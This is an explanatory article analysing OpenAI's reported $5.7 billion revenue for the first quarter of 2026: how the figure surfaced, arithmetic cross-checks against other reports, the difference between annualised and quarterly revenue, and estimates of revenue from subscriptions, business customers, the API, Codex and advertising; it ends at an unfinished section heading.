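# OpenAI's $5.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026

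## The report and its sources

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. Revenue is what a company earns from customers for services delivered in a period, before subtracting costs. It does not include money from investors. OpenAI did not announce the figure. The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry, made it public on 21 May 2026 in an article headed *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*.

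The reporter, Sri Muppidi (2026), attributed the figure to two people with knowledge of OpenAI's finances. Muppidi wrote that it was nearly $1 billion more than the revenue in the same quarter of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the chatbot Claude. According to *OpenAI's Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter*, a summary of the article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, Muppidi also reported that the quarter left OpenAI on pace for its goal of $30 billion in 2026 revenue.

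The claim that OpenAI was "on pace" to reach its $30 billion goal for 2026 assumes that revenue would keep growing fast. Four quarters at $5.7 billion would total only $22.8 billion. To reach the goal, OpenAI needed another $24.3 billion in the remaining nine months, or an average of $8.1 billion a quarter, 42% more than in the first quarter.

### What OpenAI sells

ChatGPT answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Most people use it for free, and some pay a monthly subscription for a better version. Companies buy versions for their staff. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. It also sells Codex, a coding agent that writes and changes software on instruction.

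Software developers can use the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For example, a travel company's website can send customers' questions to an OpenAI model and display the replies, without customers opening ChatGPT. The company pays OpenAI based on the amount of text sent and received, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI (2026) said its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute in March 2026.

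All of these products use computing power in two ways, for training and for inference. In training, large numbers of chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting a model's internal numbers until its output improves. The company pays for this before the model has earned anything. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and its cost rises with use, including use by people who pay nothing. In effect, customers pay for inference, while OpenAI has to fund training from whatever is left over or from investors. OpenAI's accounts probably record the two under different expenses. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) links the company's research and development spending mainly to training, and the direct cost of serving customers to inference, though it qualifies both links with "likely".

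### Why the accounts come out in pieces

OpenAI is a private company, so its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Its owners include Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and many funds. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, also holds a stake, which OpenAI valued at more than $180 billion in early 2026. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round that valued the company at $852 billion.

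Companies listed on American exchanges must publish their accounts every quarter and audited accounts once a year. OpenAI doesn't have to publish either. It does have to give information to its investors, who are now so numerous that many people see its quarterly results, and some of them talk to reporters or pass documents on. OpenAI itself occasionally chooses to publish a round number, typically alongside a funding round.

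For years, OpenAI's revenue figures have reached the public through press reports, and the $5.7 billion did so in much the same way. When OpenAI raised money in October 2024, Fortune (2024), noting that the company did not disclose its results, relied on a New York Times report that monthly revenue had reached $300 million that August. A year later, The Information reported revenue of about $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, citing financial disclosures to shareholders. Reuters repeated the figure in *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (2025), but said that it could not immediately verify it and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to its questions.

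### What came out after May

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI said it had confidentially filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. The Associated Press (2026) reported OpenAI's reason for announcing the filing: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) explains that a confidential filing lets regulators review a company's finances before investors at large can see them. SEC officials could therefore demand corrections to OpenAI's accounts, but the public could not yet check the $5.7 billion against the filing.

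Eight days later The Information published a second article, this time citing documents that OpenAI had shared with its shareholders. It again put revenue for the quarter at $5.7 billion, and reported that OpenAI had used up $3.7 billion of cash. This is better evidence than the May article, because two people describing the finances can misremember or misreport them, whereas the documents contained a set of connected figures, including the operating loss, the value of shares given to staff, and the cash in hand. Reuters again could not immediately verify the report, as Mrinmay Dey noted in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). News agencies routinely use that wording when they relay another outlet's exclusive. It means that Reuters had not confirmed the figures itself, not that it had any particular doubt about them. Several other outlets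 repeated the numbers, including The Next Web in *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*, but these reports are not further evidence because they all relied on The Information's reading of the documents.

The strongest documents of the year, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, surfaced in the same week but do not cover the quarter. Audited means that an outside accounting firm has examined the accounts and given an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. Ed Zitron published figures from the accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. His newsletter is very critical of the AI industry's finances, but he writes that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents, and the newspaper also reported on them. Revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025.

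Those totals still provide an indirect check on the source of the $5.7 billion figure. In a 2025 article, The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of that year was about 16% more than it had earned in all of 2024. That implies revenue of about $3.7 billion for 2024 (4.3 / 1.16), which matches the audited figure. One match is limited evidence, but it suggests that the figures OpenAI gives its shareholders, and that The Information obtains, match those in its accounts.

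OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, of which $4.3 billion came in the first half. That leaves about $8.8 billion for the second half, an average of $4.4 billion a quarter. The $5.7 billion figure is 30% above that average, which is unsurprising for a company whose annual revenue had just grown to three and a half times its previous level.

In a June newsletter for Fortune, *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Allie Garfinkle (2026) reserved judgment on leaked figures not seen first-hand, however good the reporters, and expected an IPO to reveal the final versions within months. That was reasonable at the time, but in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, and by early December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at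 About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The prospectus that could settle the figures is therefore still not public.

OpenAI appears never to have publicly confirmed or disputed the $5.7 billion figure, though according to press accounts it gave the number to its investors. It has since handled results the same way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed its third-quarter results on a call with investors on 10 November, that the details came from a person who asked for anonymity because the information was not public, and that OpenAI declined to comment.

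### Testing the $5.7 billion

In a post on 31 March, OpenAI wrote, "We are now generating $2B in revenue per month." Three months at that rate would make $6 billion, somewhat more than the $5.7 billion The Information reported. Most of the gap is because OpenAI gave its rate at the end of the quarter, and a growing company earns more in March than it did in January.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had said annualised revenue topped $20 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent month or other short period scaled up to a year, so $20 billion corresponds to about $1.67 billion a month. If monthly revenue rose in equal steps from $1.67 billion in December to $2 billion in March, it would have been $1.78 billion in January and $1.89 billion in February, for a first-quarter total of $5.67 billion.

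The result is this close partly by luck. Both of OpenAI's numbers are round, "topped" could mean any amount above $20 billion, and TechSpot says monthly revenue was already approaching $2 billion at the end of 2025, which would push the quarter nearer to $6 billion. It is safer to estimate a range. Three months at the December rate make $5 billion and three at the March rate make $6 billion, and the reported figure lies between them. If The Information had reported $4.5 billion or $7 billion, the figure would have contradicted OpenAI's own statements.

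On 18 August, the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's second-quarter results, which allowed a narrower test of the first-quarter figure. OpenAI had told investors that revenue grew 18%, to $6.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's account of the report, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026). Dividing $6.7 billion by 1.18 gives $5.68 billion for the first quarter. Because the reported figures are rounded, growth could be from 17.5% to 18.5% and second-quarter revenue from $6.65 billion to $6.75 billion, so first-quarter revenue could be from $5.61 billion to $5.74 billion.

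The Journal also stated the $5.7 billion first-quarter figure directly, so the division mostly confirms that its three numbers are consistent. It matters more that the Journal, citing its own unnamed sources, reported the same figure three months after The Information's article, when OpenAI had had ample opportunity to revise it.

The loss figures in The Information's two articles are also consistent with revenue of about $5.7 billion. In May the site reported that OpenAI had lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue, excluding the shares it gives to staff and some other items. The June documents showed an operating loss of $9.3 billion, including a little over $2.3 billion in staff shares, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Without those shares the loss is about $7 billion, which divided by 1.22 gives $5.7 billion.

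The comparison with Anthropic is also arithmetically correct. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was $4.73 billion, according to documents the company prepared for prospective investors. That is $970 million less than OpenAI's $5.7 billion, which is consistent with "nearly $1 billion", although the two companies count revenue differently.

The monthly figure, the shareholder documents and the second-quarter results all come from OpenAI's own bookkeeping. Their agreement is good evidence that reporters have accurately reported what OpenAI tells its investors, but weaker evidence that OpenAI counted its revenue correctly, because none of the published accounts describes the quarter's figures as audited.

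There has been at least one public dispute over the numbers OpenAI gives investors. In October the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Frank Landymore in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The discrepancy is a fair reason not to take the company's figures on trust. But the dispute concerned annualised revenue, for which a company can choose which weeks to scale up and what to include. A company has much less choice when it reports revenue for a completed quarter, and an auditor will eventually review that figure as part of the 2026 accounts.

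## Quarterly revenue and annualised revenue

OpenAI's $5.7 billion in revenue covers three months. Most of the other revenue figures circulating in spring 2026 were annualised. News reports often put quarterly and annualised figures side by side, and a reader who confuses them can be wrong by a factor of four.

### What counts as revenue

A company records revenue as it delivers a service, regardless of when the customer pays. Suppose a customer pays OpenAI $240 on 1 January for a year of service. OpenAI's cash rises by $240 that day, but it earns the money at $20 a month, so the customer adds only $60 to first-quarter revenue. At the end of March, the other $180 is still deferred revenue, a liability, because OpenAI owes the customer nine more months of service.

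Signing a contract doesn't create revenue either. If the customer signed up for the year in January but agreed to pay in December, OpenAI would receive no cash in the first quarter but would still record $60 in revenue. Listed companies report the undelivered part of their contracts separately, as "remaining performance obligations". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes this measure, which combines deferred revenue with amounts still to come under contracts that customers cannot cancel.

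Annualised revenue, in its simplest form, is the latest month's revenue times 12. The customer in the example brings in $20 in March, so the annualised figure is $240. The table shows how the measures differ when the same service is sold on different terms.

| How the customer buys | Cash, January to March | Revenue, January to March | Under contract but undelivered, 31 March | Annualised revenue, March |
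|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $240 on 1 January for the year | $240 | $60 | $180 | $240 |
| Signs for the year on 1 January, pays in December | $0 | $60 | $180 | $240 |
| Pays $20 a month from 1 January, can cancel | $60 | $60 | $0 | $240 |
| Pays $20 a month from 1 March, can cancel | $20 | $20 | $0 | $240 |

### Why annualised revenue runs ahead

A customer who joined in March adds a third as much to the quarter's revenue as one who joined in January, but the same amount to annualised revenue. A fast-growing company has many recent customers, so its annualised revenue is well above what it has earned.

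Suppose OpenAI's revenue was $1.8 billion in January, $1.9 billion in February and $2.0 billion in March, for a quarterly total of $5.7 billion. Four such quarters make $22.8 billion, while March's revenue times 12 makes $24 billion, but neither figure is a forecast. If revenue kept rising by $0.1 billion every month, the total for the calendar year would be $28.2 billion. While a company keeps growing, its annualised revenue is higher than its revenue over the past year and lower than its revenue over the next.

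The gap is much wider over a full year. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), gives the company's "ARR" as $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. ARR stands for annual recurring revenue, but OpenAI uses it loosely to mean annualised revenue. Audited revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. Treating the 2025 ARR as revenue for that year therefore overstates revenue by more than half.

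OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by multiplying its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, a person with direct knowledge of its finances told The Information in March 2026. Four-week periods are all the same length, so the result doesn't depend on how many days a month has. A company with identical sales every day would take in 11% more in March than in February because March has three more days, and multiplying each month's revenue by 12 would make that look like growth.

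### The figures of spring 2026

Three other revenue figures circulated alongside the $5.7 billion: $2 billion a month, $25 billion annualised and $30 billion annualised. They are based on different periods and on evidence of very different quality.

In March The Information reported, citing a person familiar with the figure, that OpenAI had topped $25 billion in annualised revenue "as of last month", meaning February, up from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. Journalists were still using the February figure in mid-April, when Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) compared it with a $30 billion figure that Anthropic had announced the week before, and concluded that Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI. The conclusion may well have been right, but the comparison gave Anthropic an extra month or so of growth.

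OpenAI gave the figure of $2 billion a month in its funding announcement of 31 March, without saying which month it meant. March was not quite over, so the figure probably describes February or a four-week period that ended during March. Under OpenAI's formula, $25 billion annualised means $1.92 billion in four weeks, which rounds to $2 billion. February 2026 had exactly four weeks, so the monthly and annualised figures could easily be the same measurement.

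Revenue of $2 billion a month fits a $5.7 billion quarter, but February's annualised revenue of $25 billion fits less well. The annualised figure at the end of December was $21.4 billion. Even if revenue stayed at that rate through January and at February's rate through March, the quarter would come to almost $5.9 billion. With steady growth throughout, it would be about $6.2 billion. The earlier estimate of $5.67 billion was closer to the reported revenue because it started from Friar's rounder figure of $20 billion instead of $21.4 billion.

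March may have been weaker than February, or the annualised figures may have included some sales that OpenAI's accounts did not. On the cautious estimate, the discrepancy is only about 3%, which is too small to cast much doubt on the better-sourced $5.7 billion. It does suggest that the annualised figures slightly overstated OpenAI's revenue.

The $30 billion figure is the least well supported of the three. It appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*, a short summary of The Information's May article. The summary puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at "roughly $30 billion" without naming a month, but $30 billion was also OpenAI's revenue goal for all of 2026. Zitron's *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026* draws on the same article from The Information, but mentions $30 billion only as the goal and uses the $25 billion from March for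 annualised revenue.

The Decoder may have confused the annualised rate with the target for the year, or The Information may have had a newer figure that Zitron left out. An annualised rate of $30 billion in May would mean $7.5 billion a quarter, but OpenAI reportedly had $6.7 billion in revenue from April to June, which makes that rate less likely. Until a better source turns up, it is safer to treat $30 billion as the target for the year.

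### Sales that may not last

The word "recurring" in ARR comes from companies that sell software by subscription, where most customers renew. It fits a customer who has paid $240 for the year better than a developer who spent $20 on OpenAI's API in March and has made no commitment for April, although both come to $240 of annualised revenue under the formula. OpenAI sells both subscriptions and API usage, and according to Friar it has also added usage-based pricing to its workplace subscriptions.

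How much this matters depends on how easily customers can leave. An analyst named Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", which also describes OpenAI's usage-based sales. A company that has built a product on one model is unlikely to drop it suddenly, but it can move half its requests to a cheaper rival without cancelling anything, and OpenAI would have no claim on the lost sales.

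A single unusual month is a bigger problem for annualised revenue. In May 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) relayed an anonymous story about a business that had failed to limit its employees' use of Claude and spent half a billion dollars in one month. Willison noted that multiplying that bill by 12 would add $6 billion to Anthropic's annualised revenue. Quarterly revenue would include it only once, as $0.5 billion. The story reached the public third-hand, through a consultant, and may be exaggerated, but the same arithmetic applies to any one-off purchase.

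Annualised figures are more distorted when they are based on shorter periods. In its March announcement, OpenAI wrote that its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in ARR in under six weeks. That is about $2 million a week, so the pilot had probably earned no more than about $12 million in total, around 0.2% of the quarter's revenue. In December, Friar annualised advertising sales from a single day, Cyber Monday, the biggest online shopping day of the year. Sales were running at $3 billion a year, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, which carries a TechCrunch report, but the day itself brought in about $8 million. Friar warned the audience, "I don't want to oversell it".

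Free periods and discounts can raise or lower the figure. If the $240 customer gets January to March free and can leave afterwards, OpenAI records no revenue for the quarter, and its annualised revenue from that customer rises from zero to $240 in April. If the customer instead commits to the full year with three months free, the price is $180 for 12 months of service. Under accounting rules, OpenAI would normally spread that evenly at $15 a month, which makes $45 for the first quarter and $180 annualised.

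Both results are sensible because they are calculated from revenue. Multiplying the number of subscribers by the list price can overstate revenue. In late 2025 OpenAI gave users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, and Zitron could not confirm whether OpenAI's reported total of paying customers included them. If it did, those users raised the subscriber count without adding to the $5.7 billion.

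A temporary discount makes annualised revenue too low. In November 2026 OpenAI accidentally undercharged most users for using its new GPT-6.2 models and announced the correction about a week after launch, Ammon News reports. Some of those users presumably bought fewer extra credits as a result. An annualised figure based on that period would project any lost revenue over a whole year.

### Is the measure worth using?

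The best argument for annualised revenue is that figures covering longer periods go out of date. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's revenue for the last full year was $3.7 billion, but Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue* that the company was earning about $1 billion a month, up from about $500 million at the start of the year. Revenue for 2025 came to $13.07 billion, so the annualised figure of $12 billion was only 8% too low. That was partly luck, since the weaker months before July roughly cancelled out the stronger ones after it.

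The monthly figures behind that report are also consistent with OpenAI's half-year revenue. If revenue rose in equal steps from $500 million in January to $1 billion in July, the first half of the year would total $4.25 billion, and OpenAI told shareholders it was about $4.3 billion. Annualised revenue is also available sooner. The press reported the February 2026 figure within weeks, while the first-quarter total did not appear until 21 May. Researchers use the measure for the same reason. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, for example, adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic when discussing whether AI's rapid growth can continue.

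Critics object mainly to how companies use annualised revenue. Peers, in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, complained that OpenAI and Anthropic's habit of updating the public with annualised figures was "getting old" and did not give investors quite what they need. In 2025 Zitron argued in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that the two companies were deliberately leaking these figures, which led people to believe that OpenAI would make more than $10 billion that year. OpenAI did make more than that, but Zitron was right that a company can release an annualised figure after a good month and keep quiet after a bad one.

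Annualised revenue also has no standard definition. It is not a measure under American accounting rules, and companies calculate it differently, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out. Some annualise contracts they have signed instead of revenue they have earned. OpenAI and Anthropic also use different formulas. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison. Treating subscriptions separately makes sense, because a customer who pays $20 a month pays $240 a year, and multiplying the fee by 13 would give $260. The difference between the two companies' formulas is small, but an outsider can't tell from a headline figure which formula a company used or which sales it included.

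No one audits the annualised figure either. The auditor of OpenAI's 2026 accounts has no reason to check a number the company got by multiplying a month's revenue. When Mills (2026) gave the lower figure in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, outsiders had no accounting standard for choosing between the old number and the new one.

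## Who paid: subscriptions, business customers, Codex and advertising

More than half of the $5.7 billion probably came from individuals paying for ChatGPT. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI said that business customers, which it calls "enterprise", made up more than 40% of revenue, and that it expected business sales to catch up with consumer sales by the end of the year. A 40% share of the quarter is about $2.3 billion, which leaves $3.4 billion for consumers. OpenAI appears not to have published a finer breakdown, so outsiders have to estimate each product's sales from prices and user numbers. Most of the figures in the table come from OpenAI's announcements and reports of The Information's May article, and the rest come from *OpenAI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

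| Product | Price | Size in or near the first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer plans (Go, Plus, Pro) | $8, $20 or $200 a month in the US | 55 million subscribers, about $3.4 billion |
| Business plans | About $20 to $25 per employee a month; large companies negotiate | More than 9 million paying users |
| API | Per token, depending on the model | More than 15 billion tokens a minute |
| Codex | Comes with paid plans; heavy use costs extra | More than 2 million weekly users, revenue unknown |
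| Advertising | Trial advertisers had to spend at least $200,000 | Above $100 million annualised, probably no more than about $12 million earned |

### Individual subscribers

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists the consumer prices as of 16 January. Go costs $8 a month in the United States and gives ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as the free version. Plus costs $20, adds models that reason through harder questions, and includes Codex. Pro costs $200 and offers the most powerful model. Go is cheaper in some countries. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, Willison (2026) noted that it cost ₹399 a month in India, less than $5.

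The Information reported 55 million paying consumers for the quarter, up from about 47 million at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS. If the number rose steadily, the average was 51 million. At that average, $3.4 billion over three months is about $22 per person per month.

An average of $22 per subscriber is surprisingly high, because it exceeds the price of Plus and OpenAI described the much cheaper Go as its fastest-growing plan. Pro subscribers could make up the difference, since each pays as much as 25 people on Go. If nobody had Go, about 1.3% of subscribers would need to be on Pro to raise the average to $22. If half had Go at the American price, 4.6% would need to be on Pro, or some 2.4 million people. They would have paid $1.4 billion over the three months, about a quarter of OpenAI's revenue, which seems a lot for a $200 plan.

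The $22 is more likely to be a little too high. OpenAI said businesses supplied "more than" 40% of revenue, and if they supplied 45%, the consumer average drops to $20.50. Sources also differ on whether the 55 million subscribers were counted "in the first quarter", as PYMNTS reports, or at the end of it, as Zitron does. If 55 million was the average for the quarter, each subscriber paid about $20.70, even with consumers supplying 60% of revenue. With both changes the average is $19, and a modest number of Pro subscribers could offset a large number on Go.

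It is also not certain that the 40% enterprise share includes API sales. In March, OpenAI described its API traffic as part of its enterprise business and compared enterprise with consumer sales as if the two made up all its revenue. But *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, lists "enterprise offerings" and "usage-based APIs" separately. If the 40% excluded API sales, consumers supplied well under 60% of revenue, and the average would be even lower. If consumers supplied 50%, the average would be $18.60.

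None of these corrections is large enough to make the reported numbers inconsistent. The numbers all fit a business in which the typical subscriber pays about $20.

### The 6% who pay

ChatGPT averaged about 905 million weekly active users during the quarter, so its 55 million subscribers were about 6% of them. Zitron calculated the same share and compared it with 2.6% in February 2025. He argued that the true share is probably lower, because a monthly count would also include people who use ChatGPT less than once a week. Including them would lower the share, but most of them use ChatGPT so little that they were never likely to pay for it.

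Zitron also attributed the improvement to cheap Go plans, and suspected that the count might include Indian users on their free year. The second point can be roughly checked against revenue. If 10 million of the average 51 million subscribers paid nothing, the other 41 million would have had to pay an average of $28 a month to produce $3.4 billion, or $25.50 if businesses supplied 45% of revenue. Both figures are well above the price of Plus, so the count probably doesn't include a very large number of free accounts, though this method couldn't detect a million or two.

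The point about cheap plans is stronger, because the paying share can rise quickly while revenue per subscriber falls. A Go subscriber in India and a Pro subscriber in California each add one to the 55 million, though the Californian pays about forty times as much.

### Businesses and developers

Companies can buy ChatGPT accounts at a fixed monthly price per employee (a "seat"), or pay for API use by the token. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, Dresser (2026) named Goldman Sachs and the insurer State Farm as new sources of demand in the quarter, and the coding software company Cursor and the delivery company DoorDash as customers buying more. Dresser was then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, so the examples are a sales pitch, but they show the range of buyers.

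Sacra puts paying business users at more than 9 million in February 2026. It lists standard seats on the plan for smaller companies at $20 to $25 a month, depending on billing frequency. Those prices come from a profile updated late in the year. If they also applied in the first quarter, and every business user had a standard seat, seats would have brought in between $540 million and $675 million, or at most 30% of the $2.3 billion from businesses.

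The remaining $1.6 billion or more must have come from other sources. Large companies may pay more per seat, some buy extra usage, and Microsoft pays licence fees to build OpenAI's models into its own products. But the API is probably the largest source. At 15 billion tokens a minute, OpenAI's APIs would process about 1.9 quadrillion tokens in 90 days. If the API accounted for the whole remainder, customers would have paid about 85 cents per million tokens on average.

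Sacra's price examples make that plausible. A job with 10 million tokens of input and 1 million of output cost $30 on GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026 and $1.50 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna, or $2.73 and 14 cents per million tokens. The 85 cents falls between them. The comparison is loose, because the models and prices are from October and the 15 billion tokens a minute is a rate from the end of the quarter. Still, it suggests that the API brought in more than standard business seats did, possibly more than twice as much.

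### How Codex earns money

The headline of The Information's May article described OpenAI's revenue as "Boosted by Codex". Digital Today, a South Korean technology publication, also credited growth in Codex in its summary of the article. That summary and those in PYMNTS and The Decoder give no revenue figure for Codex.

Such a figure would be difficult to define. Consider four customers who start using Codex in the same month:

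- The first already has Plus and adds nothing to revenue, because Plus includes Codex.
- The second subscribes to Plus in order to use Codex and adds $20 a month.
- The third moves from Plus to Pro to get higher limits and adds $180.
- The fourth is a company whose programmers have used up the allowance that comes with their seats. It buys $1,000 of credits, as Sacra says business customers can, and adds $1,000.

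All four use Codex, but only the last has bought anything that OpenAI could easily label as Codex revenue. OpenAI would probably record what the other three pay as subscription revenue.

Codex's user numbers still allow an estimate of how much it could have contributed. OpenAI said in March that Codex had more than 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 1 million over the quarter. If each of those people had paid $20 a month just for Codex, they would have brought in $60 million, around 1% of revenue. At $200 a month, they would have brought in $600 million, or 11%. Companies buying large amounts of credits could raise the figure, while subscribers who would have paid for ChatGPT anyway lower it. Codex was therefore probably a small part of OpenAI's first-quarter revenue, though it may have been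 a large part of the increase.

Codex kept growing quickly, and on 8 April Dresser said it had 3 million weekly users. PYMNTS reported that demand for Codex had prompted OpenAI to introduce a new mid-priced subscription. By September, OpenAI (2026) was listing Pro at both $100 and $200 a month.

### The advertising pilot

OpenAI began testing advertisements in February and shows them only to people on the free version and Go. The ads relate to the subject of the conversation, so someone planning a renovation might see one for a tool shop. OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate from the answer. According to Sacra, OpenAI at first required trial advertisers to commit $200,000, which limited the test to large companies.

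The advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualised revenue by the end of March, but it had started from zero in February and had probably earned no more than about $12 million. The revenue itself can hardly have driven the quarter's growth, although PYMNTS and The Decoder both list the ad tests among the causes.

Had sales stayed at their December level, revenue for the quarter would have been $5 billion, based on the $20 billion annualised rate that Friar gave for 2025. Growth during the quarter therefore added about $700 million. The 8 million new subscribers account for some of that. If they joined at an even pace, they paid for an average of a month and a half each, which is worth $96 million if all chose Go at the American price and $240 million if all chose Plus. Advertising contributed up to $12 million. That leaves $450 million to $590 million for business customers, Codex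 and subscribers who moved to more expensive plans.

The result depends on the starting point. With The Information's higher annualised figure of $21.4 billion for the end of 2025, growth added only about $350 million, and the part left for businesses, Codex and upgrades falls to between $100 million and $240 million. On either basis, advertising supplied no more than about 3% of the increase. Business sales plausibly deserve the credit they have been given, but on the lower estimate, ordinary new subscribers may have mattered just as much.

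吕 (2026) later wrote in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, a report for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, that OpenAI trailed Anthropic among business customers in the first half of 2026 and that Codex had attracted limited attention. This is compatible with the earlier account, since a product can grow fivefold in three months and still be small next to its main competitor.

### Customers who are also investors

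Some of OpenAI's revenue comes from companies that own part of it. The audited accounts for 2025 show that SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, according to Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, and Quartz (2026). The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, counts these payments as part of the year's $13.07 billion of revenue. If that is correct, the two investors supplied 9% of it. No equivalent figure has been published for the first quarter of 2026, but 9% of $5.7 billion would be about $510 million.

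Critics of the AI industry call this kind of money circular. An investor puts money into a company and then buys its products, which makes demand look stronger than it is. The investor can profit from doing so. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026 was roughly 35 times its annualised revenue. If investors kept applying that multiple, each extra dollar of yearly sales would add $35 to the company's value. A shareholder with a tenth of the shares could spend $1 on unused ChatGPT accounts and gain $3.50 on paper.

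In defence of these sales, an investor can also be a real customer. SoftBank and Microsoft have many employees and many uses for AI, and OpenAI can book revenue only for services it has delivered, whoever the buyer is. Other investors can also give these sales less weight once they know about them, so the 35-to-1 gain is far from guaranteed.

The charge is weak in Microsoft's case. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, mostly for research and development and the direct cost of serving customers. That is about $57 for every dollar Microsoft paid OpenAI, so any circular flow of money mainly adds to Microsoft's revenue. The charge is more reasonable for SoftBank's $867 million, which is nearly three times what Microsoft spent, and the reports on the accounts do not identify what SoftBank bought. The charge depends on whether SoftBank would have spent as much without owning shares and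 whether its staff use what it paid for, neither of which outsiders can currently determine.

Even without any revenue from either investor, OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have been $11.9 billion, more than three times the 2024 total.

### How the mix had changed by November

OpenAI's business customers overtook its consumers as a source of revenue earlier than the company had predicted. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a Wall Street Journal conference on 4 November that businesses now supplied most of its revenue, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). He also said that annualised revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter and that the enterprise business had doubled, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

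These statements are consistent. Suppose businesses supplied 45% of revenue at the start of July. If their spending doubled while total revenue rose 70%, their share would have reached 53% by the end of September. Consumer revenue would have grown by about 45%, so businesses would have become the larger source of revenue without any decline in subscriptions. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue during the third quarter than in all of 2025.

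Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. An even split would mean about $5 billion each from businesses and consumers, compared with $2.3 billion and $3.4 billion in the first quarter, so business revenue would have more than doubled. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that The Information attributed part of the growth to demand for OpenAI's recent models and image models, which increased API revenue. Coding had also become a much larger business. Sacra gives 20 million weekly active users in mid-August for OpenAI's coding and work products together, which include more than Codex.

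Businesses were spending more even though OpenAI had cut its prices. Sacra records that GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost 10 cents and 50 cents in October. A customer who switched would have to use at least ten times as many tokens for OpenAI to earn the same amount. Coding agents make such an increase possible because they can work through long tasks without someone typing each request.

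Advertising reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by 31 August, less than 200 days after launch. By then OpenAI had dropped the minimum spend, and tens of thousands of advertisers were using the service. Advertising still explains little of the growth in OpenAI's revenue. A full quarter at the August rate is worth $250 million, or 2.5% of third-quarter revenue, while total revenue rose by $3.3 billion from the second quarter. In November Landymore attributed part of the growth to a broken promise, and the complaint about the promise is fair, since Altman had once called advertising in ChatGPT a "last resort".

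Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from the large majority of users who don't subscribe. At August's rate, it brought in a little under $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users, compared with $240 a year from a Plus subscriber.

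## Gross and net revenue, and the comparison with Anthropic

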